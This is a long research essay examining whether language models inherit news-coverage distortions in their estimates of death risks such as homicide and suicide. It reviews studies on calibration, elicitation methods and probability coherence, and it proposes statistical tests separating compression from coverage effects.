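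Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) showed in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that language models can fail even at the easier task of telling possible events from impossible ones. They tested 35 models on pairs of sentences in which the impossible event used related words and the possible one did not. In one pair, either a brake or an explorer gives a car a parking ticket. Every model preferred the impossible event in at least half of such pairs, and smaller models often did better than larger ones. Reporting bias can't explain this, since nobody writes about brakes giving out parking tickets. The models were responding to the link between brakes and cars. Similarly, a model may very readily produce sentences about terrorists killing people because the words are related, and this would tell us little about how many deaths it would estimate.

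### Whether larger models remove the bias

Newer research suggests that scale alone does not solve the problem. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that, in a family of models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models answered multiple-choice questions more accurately but were no less likely to favor popular options. Larger commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same tendency. It was weakest, though still clear, in o1-mini, one of OpenAI's early models built to reason before answering. Larger models might likewise make fewer mistakes about hazards, but their remaining mistakes might still favor hazards that get more coverage.

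Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that match images with text. People who write captions seldom mention where objects are in relation to each other, how many there are or what is absent. By their estimate, only 0.1 percent of captions in one collection of two billion contained useful spatial language. Making the models larger and adding more captions of the same kind did not improve their spatial reasoning, nor did adding captions translated from other languages. When people were asked to mention the missing information, the share of captions with useful statements about what was absent rose from 2 to 52 percent.

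Several commercial models did much better on spatial questions. OpenAI's o1 scored 98 percent on these, but only 65 percent on questions about what was absent. The models' developers had not published the training data, so the higher scores could come from better data, greater scale or both.

The color and caption results are consistent with each other if scale helps a model use information that is present but outnumbered, and does little when the information is almost missing. Death counts for common causes appear in text, often as exact figures, so a larger model should be good at finding them. Scale would help less with hazards for which nobody publishes a count, or with risks to small groups that official tables don't list separately.

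### The argument that models inherit the distortion

The argument that language models inherit these distortions has three premises: text over-represents dramatic hazards, models learn how often each hazard appears in text, and they base their risk estimates on those frequencies. If all three are true, models will overestimate the risk of dramatic hazards relative to other hazards that kill as many people.

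There is very good evidence that text over-represents some hazards when measured by mentions per death or per crash. But a heavily over-represented hazard can still rank correctly against others by total mentions. Plane crashes get thousands of times more mentions per crash than car crashes, yet car crashes are mentioned almost three times as often in total. Training text also includes medical journals and statistical reports, and developers choose how much of each source to use, so counts of newspaper articles don't establish the balance of a model's whole training text. This weakens but doesn't refute the premise that training text is distorted, since Gordon and Van Durme found large distortions in general web text too.

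The main evidence that models absorb text frequencies comes from the small models of 2020. The color study is the best evidence against this, because the largest models moved toward people's judgments while their agreement with word counts stopped rising. That agreement was still 0.56 for the largest GPT-3, so text frequency still had an influence. But word counts and people's answers overlap, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.56 reflects reporting bias.

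The last premise is the most doubtful, because a model's predictions depend on the question. The text that follows "How many Americans die of homicide each year?" is usually a statistic, even if crime reports outnumber death tables in the training text. A model trained on all those reports can therefore still give the official count. This objection is weaker for hazards without a familiar statistic, where the model has to construct an answer from whatever else it has learned.

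There is also evidence that models hold better information about likelihood than their word probabilities suggest. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded models' internal activity as they processed sentences about probable, improbable and impossible events. The average difference in activity between two kinds of event gave the researchers a direction in the model's internal space, which they used to classify new sentences. In models with at least two billion parameters, this method matched or beat classification by sentence probability, sometimes by a wide margin.

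In one example, only 5 percent of people said someone could stay awake for five years. Sentence probabilities predicted that 60 percent would say so, and the internal directions predicted 25 percent. However, Lepori and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that these directions affect what a model writes. A model could represent an event as unlikely and still give a poor answer about it. Kauf (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, found that comparing sentence probabilities often gave better results than directly asking models how plausible something was.

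Language models are therefore less likely to inherit a distorted estimate of annual homicides than of deaths from hazards that get heavy coverage but have no well-known death toll. A test limited to the leading causes of death could miss such distortions.

### Distortion that a model could add

A model can also change the balance of a text it summarizes. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had an early version of ChatGPT shorten a story, then shorten its own summary. They took the material from five experiments in which people had favored certain kinds of content, and ChatGPT's summaries favored the same kinds.

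In one experiment, the text described consumer products such as a running shoe. The share of statements ChatGPT kept was about 52 percentage points higher for threats, such as a strap that could sprain an ankle, than for neutral or merely negative statements. In another experiment, a character saw a man taking an old woman's bag, who could have been stealing it or helping her. ChatGPT mostly interpreted ambiguous details like this one negatively.

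Most of the change happened in the first summary, so a chatbot that condenses a news article once could have the same effect. But each experiment had only five runs and used a single prompt. The statements about shoes were also meant to help a friend decide whether to buy a pair, and a sensible adviser would keep the warning about sprained ankles. Keeping threats in a summary is different from overestimating how often they occur, though it could affect the estimates of a reader or another model that later relied on the summary.

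Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, got a different result with a more recent model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They passed texts through chains of 100 retellings and found that emotional language became milder. They also used an invented news article about library renovations, which contained 26 details. On average, about nine survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 retellings. Names and places tended to last, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt soon disappeared. An article about a murder might similarly keep the victim's name but lose the city's murder rate. The two studies used different prompts and texts as well as different models, so they don't show that newer models in general have stopped favoring threats.

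Developers also train most chatbots further after next-word training, often using people's ratings of their answers. Raters who believe that homicide is more common than suicide could reward answers that agree with them, which would teach the model a popular error even if its training text had the right figures. Raters who checked official statistics would instead help correct errors the model had learned from that text. Raters might also prefer a cautious or reassuring tone, and so raise or lower all of the model's estimates together.

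The evidence on this is indirect. Kauf's 2024 comparison found that further training to follow instructions usually left a model's sensitivity to plausibility unchanged and sometimes reduced it. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested models' forecasts for optimism and pessimism. Anthropic's small model, Haiku 4.5, leaned toward optimism, while its mid-sized model, Sonnet 4.6, leaned toward pessimism and was more pessimistic than Opus, the largest of the three. On health questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini was strongly optimistic and Sonnet 4.6 was pessimistic.

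*OptimismBench* attributes these differences to how each model learned to behave after its initial training. The results rule out a simple effect of model size, but not an effect of training text, which can differ even between models from one company. General optimism would lower estimates for both heart disease and terrorism, so it could not by itself explain why a model overestimated only the hazards that make the news.

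## What counts as a model's estimate of a risk

The 2020 tests of small models looked at the probabilities that models gave to words, but someone who asks a chatbot about murder gets a number or a sentence. Researchers have treated both word probabilities and chatbot answers as the model's estimate. Elicitation is the method of getting an estimate from a person or a model, and a tester could elicit at least five different things from one model about homicide in the United States.

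| Form of estimate | How to get it | Correct answer for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of answer words | Read the model's probabilities for "homicide" and "suicide" as the next word after "The coroner ruled the death a" | Depends on what the probability stands for |
| Stated number | Ask how many US residents died by homicide | 20,162 |
| Spread over repeated runs | Ask for that number in 100 separate conversations | 20,162 every time |
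| Danger rating | Ask how dangerous homicide is, from 1 to 10 | None |
| Choice between hazards | Ask whether homicide or suicide killed more people | Suicide |

Answers such as "unlikely" are even harder to compare, because models tend to assign higher probabilities to these words than people do, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026).

### What the probability of a word stands for

Suppose a model's training text contains four reports of a coroner's homicide ruling for every report of a suicide ruling. A model that matched the frequencies in this text would give "homicide" a probability of 80 percent. But homicides made up 29 percent of the 68,986 American deaths from the two causes in 2024, so a model describing the world should give 29 percent. If a user wanted the best single guess about one such death, the model should always answer "suicide", giving "homicide" a probability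 near zero.

Each of these figures is correct for a different purpose. In *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, Wagner and Abend (2025) distinguish between completing a text, giving the best response and reporting the probability of an event. They argue that researchers often wrongly expect these tasks to produce the same probabilities. The 80 percent figure would show a strong effect of media coverage, but the same model might also state both death counts exactly because it has memorized them.

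A model can give conflicting answers about a risk even when the prompt contains all the relevant figures. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.3-70B the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff inside and outside surgical wards. When they asked for the probability that a worker named Sam had anxiety, the model assigned a probability of 99.96 percent to the correct option, 11 percent. When they had it complete a sentence about what Sam was most likely to suffer from, it assigned 99.08 percent to "anxiety", although burnout was more likely, at about 15 percent. The model then calculated both figures correctly but still answered that Sam probably had anxiety.

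The multiple-choice task was easier than the sentence completion. Anxiety affected 13 percent of surgical staff and 10 percent of the others, so the answer had to lie between those figures, and 11 percent was the only option that did. To complete the sentence, the model had to compare three conditions before it had written any calculations. But Mondal and colleagues found similar gaps in ten models and in simpler problems with dice and coins.

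### Calibration and the folktexts study

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A model that gives each of 200 counties a 30 percent chance of a homicide next year is calibrated on those counties if about 60 of them have one. A calibrated model can still be uninformative, because it could give every county the average rate across counties as its chance. Judging calibration takes many cases, so one wrong figure for national homicides isn't enough to show that a model is poorly calibrated.

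A common measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the cases into groups, often ten, by the probability the model gave, and compare each group's average probability with the share of its events that happened. If group *m* has *n*ₘ of the *n* cases, an average probability of *r*ₘ and an actual share of *y*ₘ, the error is the sum of (*n*ₘ ÷ *n*) × |*y*ₘ − *r*ₘ| over all groups. Zero is perfect, and 0.24 means the probabilities are off by 24 percentage points on average.

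In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) measured this for 17 models using folktexts, their software for turning US Census survey responses into questions. In the main task, they gave a model ten facts about a person, such as age and sex, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They either read the model's probabilities for the answer letters A and B or asked it to state a probability as a number. They also compared models before and after instruction training, which uses examples of requests and good responses.

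| Calibration error | Answer letters, before instruction training | Answer letters, after | Stated number, before | Stated number, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 0.24 | – | 0.05 |

Before instruction training, models gave answer-letter probabilities close to 50 percent and were underconfident. After it, these probabilities were often near 0 or 100 percent, even when the facts in the prompt gave little indication of a person's income. For most of the instruction-trained models, with Yi 34B the main exception, stated numbers were better calibrated than answer-letter probabilities. However, the stated numbers were slightly worse at separating high earners from low earners.

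Wagner and Abend's distinction may explain why this happens. Instruction training rewards the best response, and the best response to a question with two options is the more likely option, even if it is only slightly more likely. When a trained model gives "suicide" 99 percent in a choice against "homicide", that figure may reflect only confidence that suicide is more common. It would be a mistake to read the remaining 1 percent as the model's estimate of homicide's share of the deaths.

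Later studies disagree about which form is better calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar errors for both in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, with stated confidence often slightly better. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, are usually less well calibrated when they state their confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the method of measurement can change which form appears better, even for the same answers. These studies mostly concern a model's confidence that its answer is right, whereas the folktexts questions concerned outcomes that nobody could know from the facts given. The folktexts result therefore supports asking for numbers when the question is how often something happens,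 though the models tested are now old.

Models also often round stated confidence to multiples of 5 percent, which would turn an American's roughly 0.006 percent chance of dying by homicide in a year into zero. Testers who want a usable figure for a rare hazard should ask for a number of deaths or a rate per 100,000. However, in a risk assessment in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of models diverged from human experts on counts, such as the number of attempts per actor, while coming close to them on probabilities.

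### Probabilities that do not add up

A set of estimates can also be inconsistent. The probability of a homicide in some town this year, plus the probability of a suicide there without a homicide, must equal the probability that at least one of them happens. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models follow rules like this one, using 24 pairs of weather and political events. All four broke the rules in much the same pattern as people do, although the larger models deviated less.

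Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models behave as if they combined a few samples of evidence with a prior expectation near 50 percent. In their formula, the average answer for an underlying probability θ is (*N*θ + β) ÷ (*N* + 2β), where *N* is the number of samples and β is the strength of the pull toward 50 percent. With *N* = 8 and β = 1, the average answer is 0.8θ + 0.1. If the underlying probabilities for the town are 0.3 for a homicide, 0.2 for a suicide without a homicide and 0.5 for either, the model's average answers will be 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two add up to 0.60 instead of 0.50.

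This pull compresses estimates, so a model may overestimate the chance of a homicide in a small town even if news coverage has no influence on it.

Newer models make some of these errors much less often. *OptimismBench* reports that five models rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone in at most 10 percent of cases. But when the evidence for an event became stronger, the same models moved their estimates the wrong way in 27 to 47 percent of cases. Answer-word probabilities can also be inconsistent. When X and Y can't both be true, the probability of "X or Y" should equal the sum of their separate probabilities, but in *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B gave "X or Y" about 4 percentage points less than that sum.

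The law of total probability requires an estimated death rate for a population to equal the average of the estimates for its subgroups, weighted by their size, or P(X) = Σ P(*z*) × P(X given *z*). If a model puts the homicide rate at 10 per 100,000 for men and 3 for women, and half the population is male, its national figure should be 6.5. An answer of 9 would contradict the model's subgroup figures.

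In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split populations into smaller subgroups, asked models about each one and added up the answers. The totals often differed from the direct estimates that leading models gave for the whole population. When the models answered as members of described groups, the totals built from small subgroups were often closer to human data than the direct estimates were, a pattern that Wolf and colleagues call the macro fallacy. The models apparently had useful knowledge about subgroups that they did not use in their overall answers. A model could therefore give a distorted national figure for homicide but fairly good figures for men and women at each age.

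But the sum is not always the better estimate. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven current models on problems such as finding the likely cause of a fault from an inspection log. He asked in separate conversations for the direct answer and for the parts needed to calculate it. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and calculated answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, they differed by more, even when Potash reworded the questions. Where the difference was large, Gemini's calculated answer was usually closer to the truth, while for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer had the smaller average error.

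Potash supplied the needed evidence in each prompt, so his results show that the best models can combine probabilities consistently when they have it. Answers to questions about national homicide rates also depend on what a model learned in training, and the national count it learned may come from a different year than the rates for men and women.

### Repeated runs

Chatbots usually choose among likely words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a model gives homicide counts from 15,000 to 30,000 across 100 separate conversations, the spread shows that its answer is unstable, but not where the true figure probably lies, since a model could give the same wrong number every time.

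A tester might instead describe an American who died by either homicide or suicide, ask which it was, and count the answers over 1,000 runs. Even a model that had learned the true shares would be unlikely to answer "homicide" in 29 percent of the runs, which is the correct share. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed every test of whether their answers in separate runs followed a distribution specified in the prompt. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) found that answers from separate runs clustered too closely around the most typical one, and that asking a model for the whole distribution at once worked better.

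A model's estimate also varies with the reasoning it writes beforehand. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A single answer given after written reasoning therefore partly reflects that particular chain of thought.

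### Ratings and choices

Smolin and Wilder also provide the best evidence that different forms of estimate can agree. For each of 500 cases in three fields, including screening for kidney disease, they asked models for 16 outputs: a probability, two ratings of likelihood and 13 decisions. In the strongest models, one inferred degree of belief predicted most of these outputs well, and the stated probability alone accounted for over 90 percent of that predictive power. In weaker models, presenting the same odds as a bet could change the decision.

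In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a small gap between the probabilities models state and the decisions they make. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, for a diagnosis. Predicting the patient's true condition from both answers, rather than from the stated probability alone, reduced the error by about 5 percent for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. The models' diagnoses therefore drew on information that was missing from their stated probabilities.

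All of these outputs concerned the chance of one event, so they should agree. But a danger rating concerns risk perception, so a model that rates homicide 9 and suicide 6, then correctly answers that suicide kills more people, hasn't necessarily contradicted itself. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models expressed far more concern than people about health and moral risks, but were often less cautious than people when asked whether they would take risks. The tone of news stories about murder could raise a model's danger rating for homicide without changing its estimate of how many people die from it.

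When a model chooses between two options, their order can decide the answer. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models chose which of two texts was more relevant to a search, and swapping the order reversed between 24 and 45 percent of their choices. In about three-quarters of those reversals, the model's confidence was above 95 percent in both orders. If a tester asks only "homicide or suicide?" and never swaps the two, a preference for the first option could look like an effect of the news.

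### What a claim of inherited distortion must specify

The claim that a model overestimates homicide could refer to its word completions, its stated counts, or its choices about which of two causes of death is more common. Media coverage can affect one of these without affecting the others. Word completions follow the mix of reports in the training text most directly, while a stated count can come from a memorized statistic. A choice changes only when an error is large enough to reverse the order of the two causes. These forms can also agree and still be distorted, since a model that wrongly put homicides at 60,000 could consistently choose homicide as the more common cause.

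Anyone who claims that a model has inherited a distortion should name the form of estimate and give the exact prompt, including the population, year and unit, because small additions to a prompt can change the estimate. In *OptimismBench*, one sentence of positive context raised estimates by 13 to 15 percentage points, and one negative sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) found that asking for five estimates with weights, instead of five without, increased the average error on base-rate problems by 2.75 points. Applying the weights barely changed the results, so most of the increase came from asking for them.

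The claim should also specify whether the model wrote out its reasoning and whether it could search the web. Writing out its reasoning lets a model recall a death count or check one figure against another. With search, the answer may come from the retrieved pages rather than from what the model learned in training, so testers studying the effects of training should turn search off. They should leave it on if they are studying the advice people receive from a chatbot that normally uses it.

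## How to test whether coverage drives the estimates

Suppose a language model without web search overestimates how many Americans die by homicide. News coverage could be the reason, but a model with only a vague idea of all death counts would make similar errors. To tell these explanations apart, a tester needs estimates for many hazards, including some that kill many people but get little coverage and some that kill few but get a lot.

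As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether media coverage drives a current language model's risk estimates, though one could have gone unnoticed in a medical or psychology journal. A full test would collect the model's numerical estimates for a range of hazards, measure deaths and media coverage for each hazard, and work out how much deaths and coverage each contribute to the estimates. Researchers have tried parts of this design on other subjects, such as the areas of countries and the lengths of rivers. The hazard tests below are therefore proposals, and the numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

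### Matched pairs

The simplest test compares two hazards that kill about the same number of people but get very different amounts of coverage, such as suicide and homicide among Americans aged 15 to 24. For 2024, an accurate model would estimate about 24 percent more suicides than homicides, while a model whose estimates followed coverage might estimate several times as many homicides as suicides. Compression could not make the homicide estimate higher than the suicide estimate, because it only brings estimates for rarer and more common hazards closer together.

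A single pair proves little, since homicide and suicide differ in many ways besides coverage. The tester could use 20 pairs, with each hazard appearing only once, and count how often the more heavily covered hazard gets the higher estimate. That hazard should be slightly deadlier in half of the pairs, so that a model that knows the true order wouldn't favor it overall. If coverage made no difference, the more heavily covered hazard would get the higher estimate in about half of the pairs. Chance alone would give it the higher estimate in 15 or more of the 20 pairs only about 2 percent of the time.

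Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, used this kind of balancing on questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They measured the popularity of each river, city or building by page views, then selected comparisons so that the more popular one had the higher value exactly half the time. They also balanced three other features: the order of the two names in the prompt, the names' association with words like "longest", and whether the model's own numerical estimates ranked the pair correctly. Each of the 16 possible combinations of these four yes-or-no features appeared equally often, so an apparent effect of popularity could not come from any of the other three.

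In ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy was roughly 1.1 to 1.25 times as high when popularity pointed to the right answer as when it pointed to the wrong one. For a model that was right 60 percent of the time overall, a ratio of 1.2 would mean about 65 percent accuracy when popularity pointed to the right answer and 55 percent when it didn't. Ranking the two items by the model's own stated numbers gave more correct answers than asking it to choose, so the models often had the information to do better. A tester comparing hazards should therefore ask for both death counts as well as a choice, because a coverage effect might appear only in the choice.

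### Separating compression from coverage

Matched pairs leave out any hazard without a close partner, such as heart disease. A regression can use all of them:

log(estimate) = *a* + *b* · log(deaths) + *c* · log(coverage) + error

"Estimate" is the number of deaths the language model gives for a hazard, "deaths" is the true number for the same population and period, and "coverage" is the number of articles about the hazard. The logarithms are base 10, so an increase of 1 in a logarithm means a tenfold increase in the original number. The tester finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that minimize the sum of squared errors across all the hazards.

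The constant *a* raises or lowers every estimate by the same factor. Doubling all the estimates would raise *a* by 0.3. The slope *b* describes how fast estimates rise with deaths when coverage stays the same. If *b* is 1, ten times the deaths means ten times the estimate, and if *b* is below 1, the estimate rises by less than that, which is compression. The slope *c* is the coverage effect. When *c* is above 0, the more heavily covered of two equally deadly hazards gets the higher estimate. The error term contains everything else, such as a memorized figure for one disease. A perfectly accurate model would have *a* = 0, *b* = 1, *c* = 0 and no error.

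Compression alone can look like an effect of news coverage. If *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0, two hazards whose death tolls are 10,000-fold apart get estimates only 100-fold apart, since the square root of 10,000 is 100. With *a* = 1.5, a hazard that kills 10 people gets an estimate of 100, which is ten times too high, and one that kills 100,000 gets an estimate of 10,000, which is ten times too low. If the rare hazard is a kind of animal attack and the common one a chronic disease, a reader might attribute these errors to news coverage, even though coverage has no effect in this example.

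The size of *c* matters as much as its sign. If two hazards kill the same number of people but one gets 100 times the coverage, their estimates differ by a factor of 100 to the power *c*, which is about 1.6 if *c* is 0.1 and 10 if *c* is 0.5. A factor of 1.6 would rarely mislead anyone about which hazards matter, but a factor of 10 could make a minor hazard look like a major one.

The same coverage effect may reverse the order of one pair of hazards but not another. The next table gives the smallest *c* that would put homicide above suicide, based on figures from the Oregon and Swiss studies of human judgment.

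| Study | Suicides per homicide | Homicide coverage relative to suicide | *c* needed if *b* = 1 | *c* needed if *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 1970s | 1.3 | 9.6 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 20 | 13 | 1.17 | 0.58 |

A weak coverage effect could reverse the order of the Oregon pair, but even a strong one would leave the Swiss pair in the right order. A single pair of hazards with unequal death tolls also isn't enough to separate *b* from *c*. The Swiss students' typical estimate for suicide was six times their estimate for homicide, which fits *b* = 0.6 with no coverage effect and *b* = 1 with *c* = 0.47 equally well. Telling these two explanations apart requires a wider set of hazards.

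A value of *b* below 1 also does not necessarily mean that the estimates are compressed when *c* is above 0. If *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.2, a hazard with ten times the deaths and ten times the coverage of another gets ten times the estimate. The tester also needs to say whether coverage means total articles or articles per death, because using articles per death leaves *c* unchanged but changes the slope for deaths from *b* to *b* + *c*.

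### When deaths and coverage rise together

If the deadliest hazards also got the most coverage, it would be hard to tell from a regression whether the estimates follow death tolls or coverage. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with countries in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. The number of times a country's name appeared in a large training text correlated at 0.62 with its area, so a model that always named the more familiar country as the larger one would often be right.

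The Oregon researchers first fitted a curve predicting people's estimates from deaths, then looked for a link between coverage and the variation the curve didn't explain. When deaths and coverage correlate, the curve absorbs part of the coverage effect. At a correlation of 0.6, a straight-line version of this method would recover only 64 percent of *c*. Fitting both slopes at once avoids this bias, but the estimate of *c* is still less precise than it would be if deaths and coverage were uncorrelated.

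A test might include 40 hazards, with typical errors of a factor of two and coverage that typically varies tenfold around its average. If the correlation between deaths and coverage were 0.6, the 95 percent interval for *c* would extend about 0.12 to either side, which is narrow enough to detect a *c* of 0.5 but not one of 0.1. At a correlation of 0.9, the interval would extend about 0.22 to either side. Asking each question a hundred more times would not help much, because the test would still have only 40 hazards.

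To break the correlation between frequency and coverage, a tester could choose equal numbers of hazards from four groups: common and heavily covered, common and lightly covered, rare and heavily covered, and rare and lightly covered. The last group is the hardest to fill because few people write about hazards that are both rare and dull, but without it every rare hazard in the test would be heavily covered.

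### Memorized figures and familiar lessons

Accurate national totals may only show that a model has memorized them. A tester can instead ask for figures it is less likely to have memorized, those for places and groups that rarely appear in print, such as drownings among women over 65 in one state over five years. CDC WONDER, the federal database that Our World in Data used for its death counts, can supply many of the true numbers. The groups must not be too small, because a count of nine deaths typically varies by a third through chance alone, compared with 5 percent for a count of about 400. A model might also multiply a memorized national total by the group's share of the population, so the test should include groups whose death rates are far from the national average, for which this shortcut gives wrong answers.

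Models have also very probably learned about the 1978 study, because so many textbooks describe it. A model asked whether homicide or suicide kills more people could repeat the textbook lesson that people overestimate homicide. It could also overcorrect and put homicide too low, which would push *c* below zero. Using hazards outside the original list of 41 makes this less likely, as does asking for a statistic without mentioning the news, fear or risk perception. If *c* is near zero for the original causes and clearly positive for the new ones, recitation or memorized totals are hiding an effect.

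Learning that news exaggerates dramatic deaths may not be enough to correct a model's estimates, however. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and two open models on several kinds of biased judgment, though not on hazards and their coverage. Prompts meant to counter the bias greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option in a list. But on judgment problems such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it, such prompts lowered accuracy by 4.4 percent. A researcher could ask every hazard question twice, with and without a warning that news exaggerates dramatic deaths. A large change in *c* would mean that the lesson affects the answers when the prompt mentions it.

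### What counts as a death and what counts as coverage

Some hazards have no agreed death toll. Published figures for Americans killed by medical errors each year range from about 22,000 to more than 400,000, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *‘Medical errors are the third leading cause of death’ and other statistics* (2023). A model that answered 250,000 could be more than ten times too high or well below the truth, depending on how deaths from medical error are defined.

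The same article suggests a media effect that *c* would not measure. News stories kept repeating the high figures, while the author knew of no mainstream outlet that had covered the estimate of 22,000. A model could learn an inflated number because journalists prefer it, even if the hazard gets little coverage. A tester could check for this separately by seeing whether models give the most often published figure or the best supported one.

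The death count and the coverage count for a cause can also measure different things. Our World in Data counts deaths from Alzheimer's disease alone, but its news search for that cause includes the word "dementia". Its count of diabetes coverage includes articles on the price of insulin. These choices suit a study of what readers hear about, but a test of a model needs one definition for the death count, the news search and the prompt. Some causes are hard to search for. Pachur notes that the German study collected no coverage figures for four causes, including firearm accidents and venomous bites, because journalists might describe them in many ways.

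Random errors in the coverage figures usually pull *c* toward zero, so a poor measure can hide a real effect, and it is better to use several. Pachur reached the same conclusions with all three of the Oregon researchers' measures, two based on newspapers and one on participants' ratings of how often they had heard of each cause in the media. For a model, a tester could compare article counts from national newspapers, local newspapers and general web text. It would also help to draw the counts from a large archive before taking their logarithms, because a hazard with zero articles has no logarithm.

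### Wording and dread

Small changes in a question can produce differences that look like coverage effects. Lehmann and colleagues asked about each pair in 12 ways, using three wordings that asked for the higher value and three that asked for the lower, each with the names in both orders. The order of the names mattered more than popularity in every model. The smallest Qwen3 model they tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct answer was in the position it tended to choose.

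A question that asks for one number has no order to swap, but its wording can still influence the answer. For example, a reference figure in the prompt could pull the answer toward it, as happened with the Oregon students. A tester should leave such figures out or vary them. Fitting the regression separately for each wording would show how stable *c* is. If *c* were 0.4 with one wording and −0.1 with another, their average would not mean much.

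Heavily covered hazards also tend to be dreaded. A model might give high estimates for homicide because of the frightening language people use to write about it, rather than the number of articles. To check this, a tester could add a dread rating for each hazard to the regression. Pachur's drama ratings for the 41 causes could serve as a rough substitute. If *c* stayed about the same, the amount of coverage would have an effect that drama doesn't explain.

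If *c* fell to zero with dread held fixed, the result would be harder to interpret. Coverage may itself make a hazard frightening, and controlling for dread would then remove part of the effect under study. A study should therefore report *c* both with and without the dread rating. Hazards that get plenty of undramatic coverage, such as diabetes with its stories about insulin prices, are especially useful for separating the effects of coverage and dread.

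### Counting mentions in open training text

Even a well-measured *c* is a correlation. Murder is also a common subject of novels and films, so a model could overestimate it because of fiction rather than news. For models with public training text, testers can count mentions of a risk in that text instead of relying on newspaper archives.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of pretraining data for OLMo, a family of fully open models. They then had the models compare pairs of these by popularity. The resulting rankings correlated with the counts at 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Wikipedia page views correlated with the same counts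 at 0.76.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow training text more closely than real popularity. That conclusion depends partly on how well the judgments match page views, which these correlations don't show because they all involve the training text. Popularity is also an awkward test case because it nearly means being mentioned often. The number of deaths from a hazard is a standard independent of how often the hazard is mentioned. A tester could count news stories, fiction and published death totals separately and see which best predicts the models' estimates.

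### Changing the training text

The best evidence that coverage drives the estimates would come from changing the coverage and training again. Chan and colleagues have done this for comparisons between countries, in the existing study most similar to the hazard regression. They trained small models of 163 million parameters from scratch and paused at many points to ask which of two countries was larger. At each point, they predicted the model's choices from the log ratio of the countries' mentions so far, the log ratio of their true areas, and the order of their names.

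The models at first chose the country they had seen more often, then the one in a particular position, and finally the larger one. When the researchers selected training text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the models relied less on mentions early in training and learned the right answers sooner. Selecting text this way also changes its topics, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, so mentions may not be the only cause.

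The small models also learned to compare areas when sentences stating the correct comparison made up 0.1 percent of the training text, but not when they made up 0.01 percent. The largest OLMo-2 model had no such added sentences. At the earliest stage of its training, mentions were the best predictor for 15 of 18 kinds of question. Later in training, true areas best predicted its choices between countries. A similar study of hazards might find that *c* starts high and falls as a model learns the statistics, but stays high where the text contains few of them.

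Training from scratch is expensive, so *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) proposes editing only a stretch of the training text. The researcher finds the documents in that stretch likely to affect the answers to the questions of interest, edits them, and restarts training from a copy of the model saved just before it. The researcher then compares the new model with the original. One case study swapped the gender of pronouns in documents about certain professions to see whether the model's gender bias changed. The paper's results suggest that current methods for finding the relevant documents miss part of what shapes a model's behavior.

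For hazards, the edit could add or remove murder stories while leaving every death statistic in place. By the regression, ten times the coverage should multiply the estimate by about 3.2 if *c* is 0.5, and by about 1.26 if *c* is 0.1. But if the edited stretch is only 1 percent of the text so far, ten times as many murder stories in it raise total coverage by 9 percent. Even with *c* at 0.5, the estimate would then rise by only about 4 percent, unless recent text has more influence than older text. Finding no change after a short edit would therefore be weak evidence that coverage has no effect.

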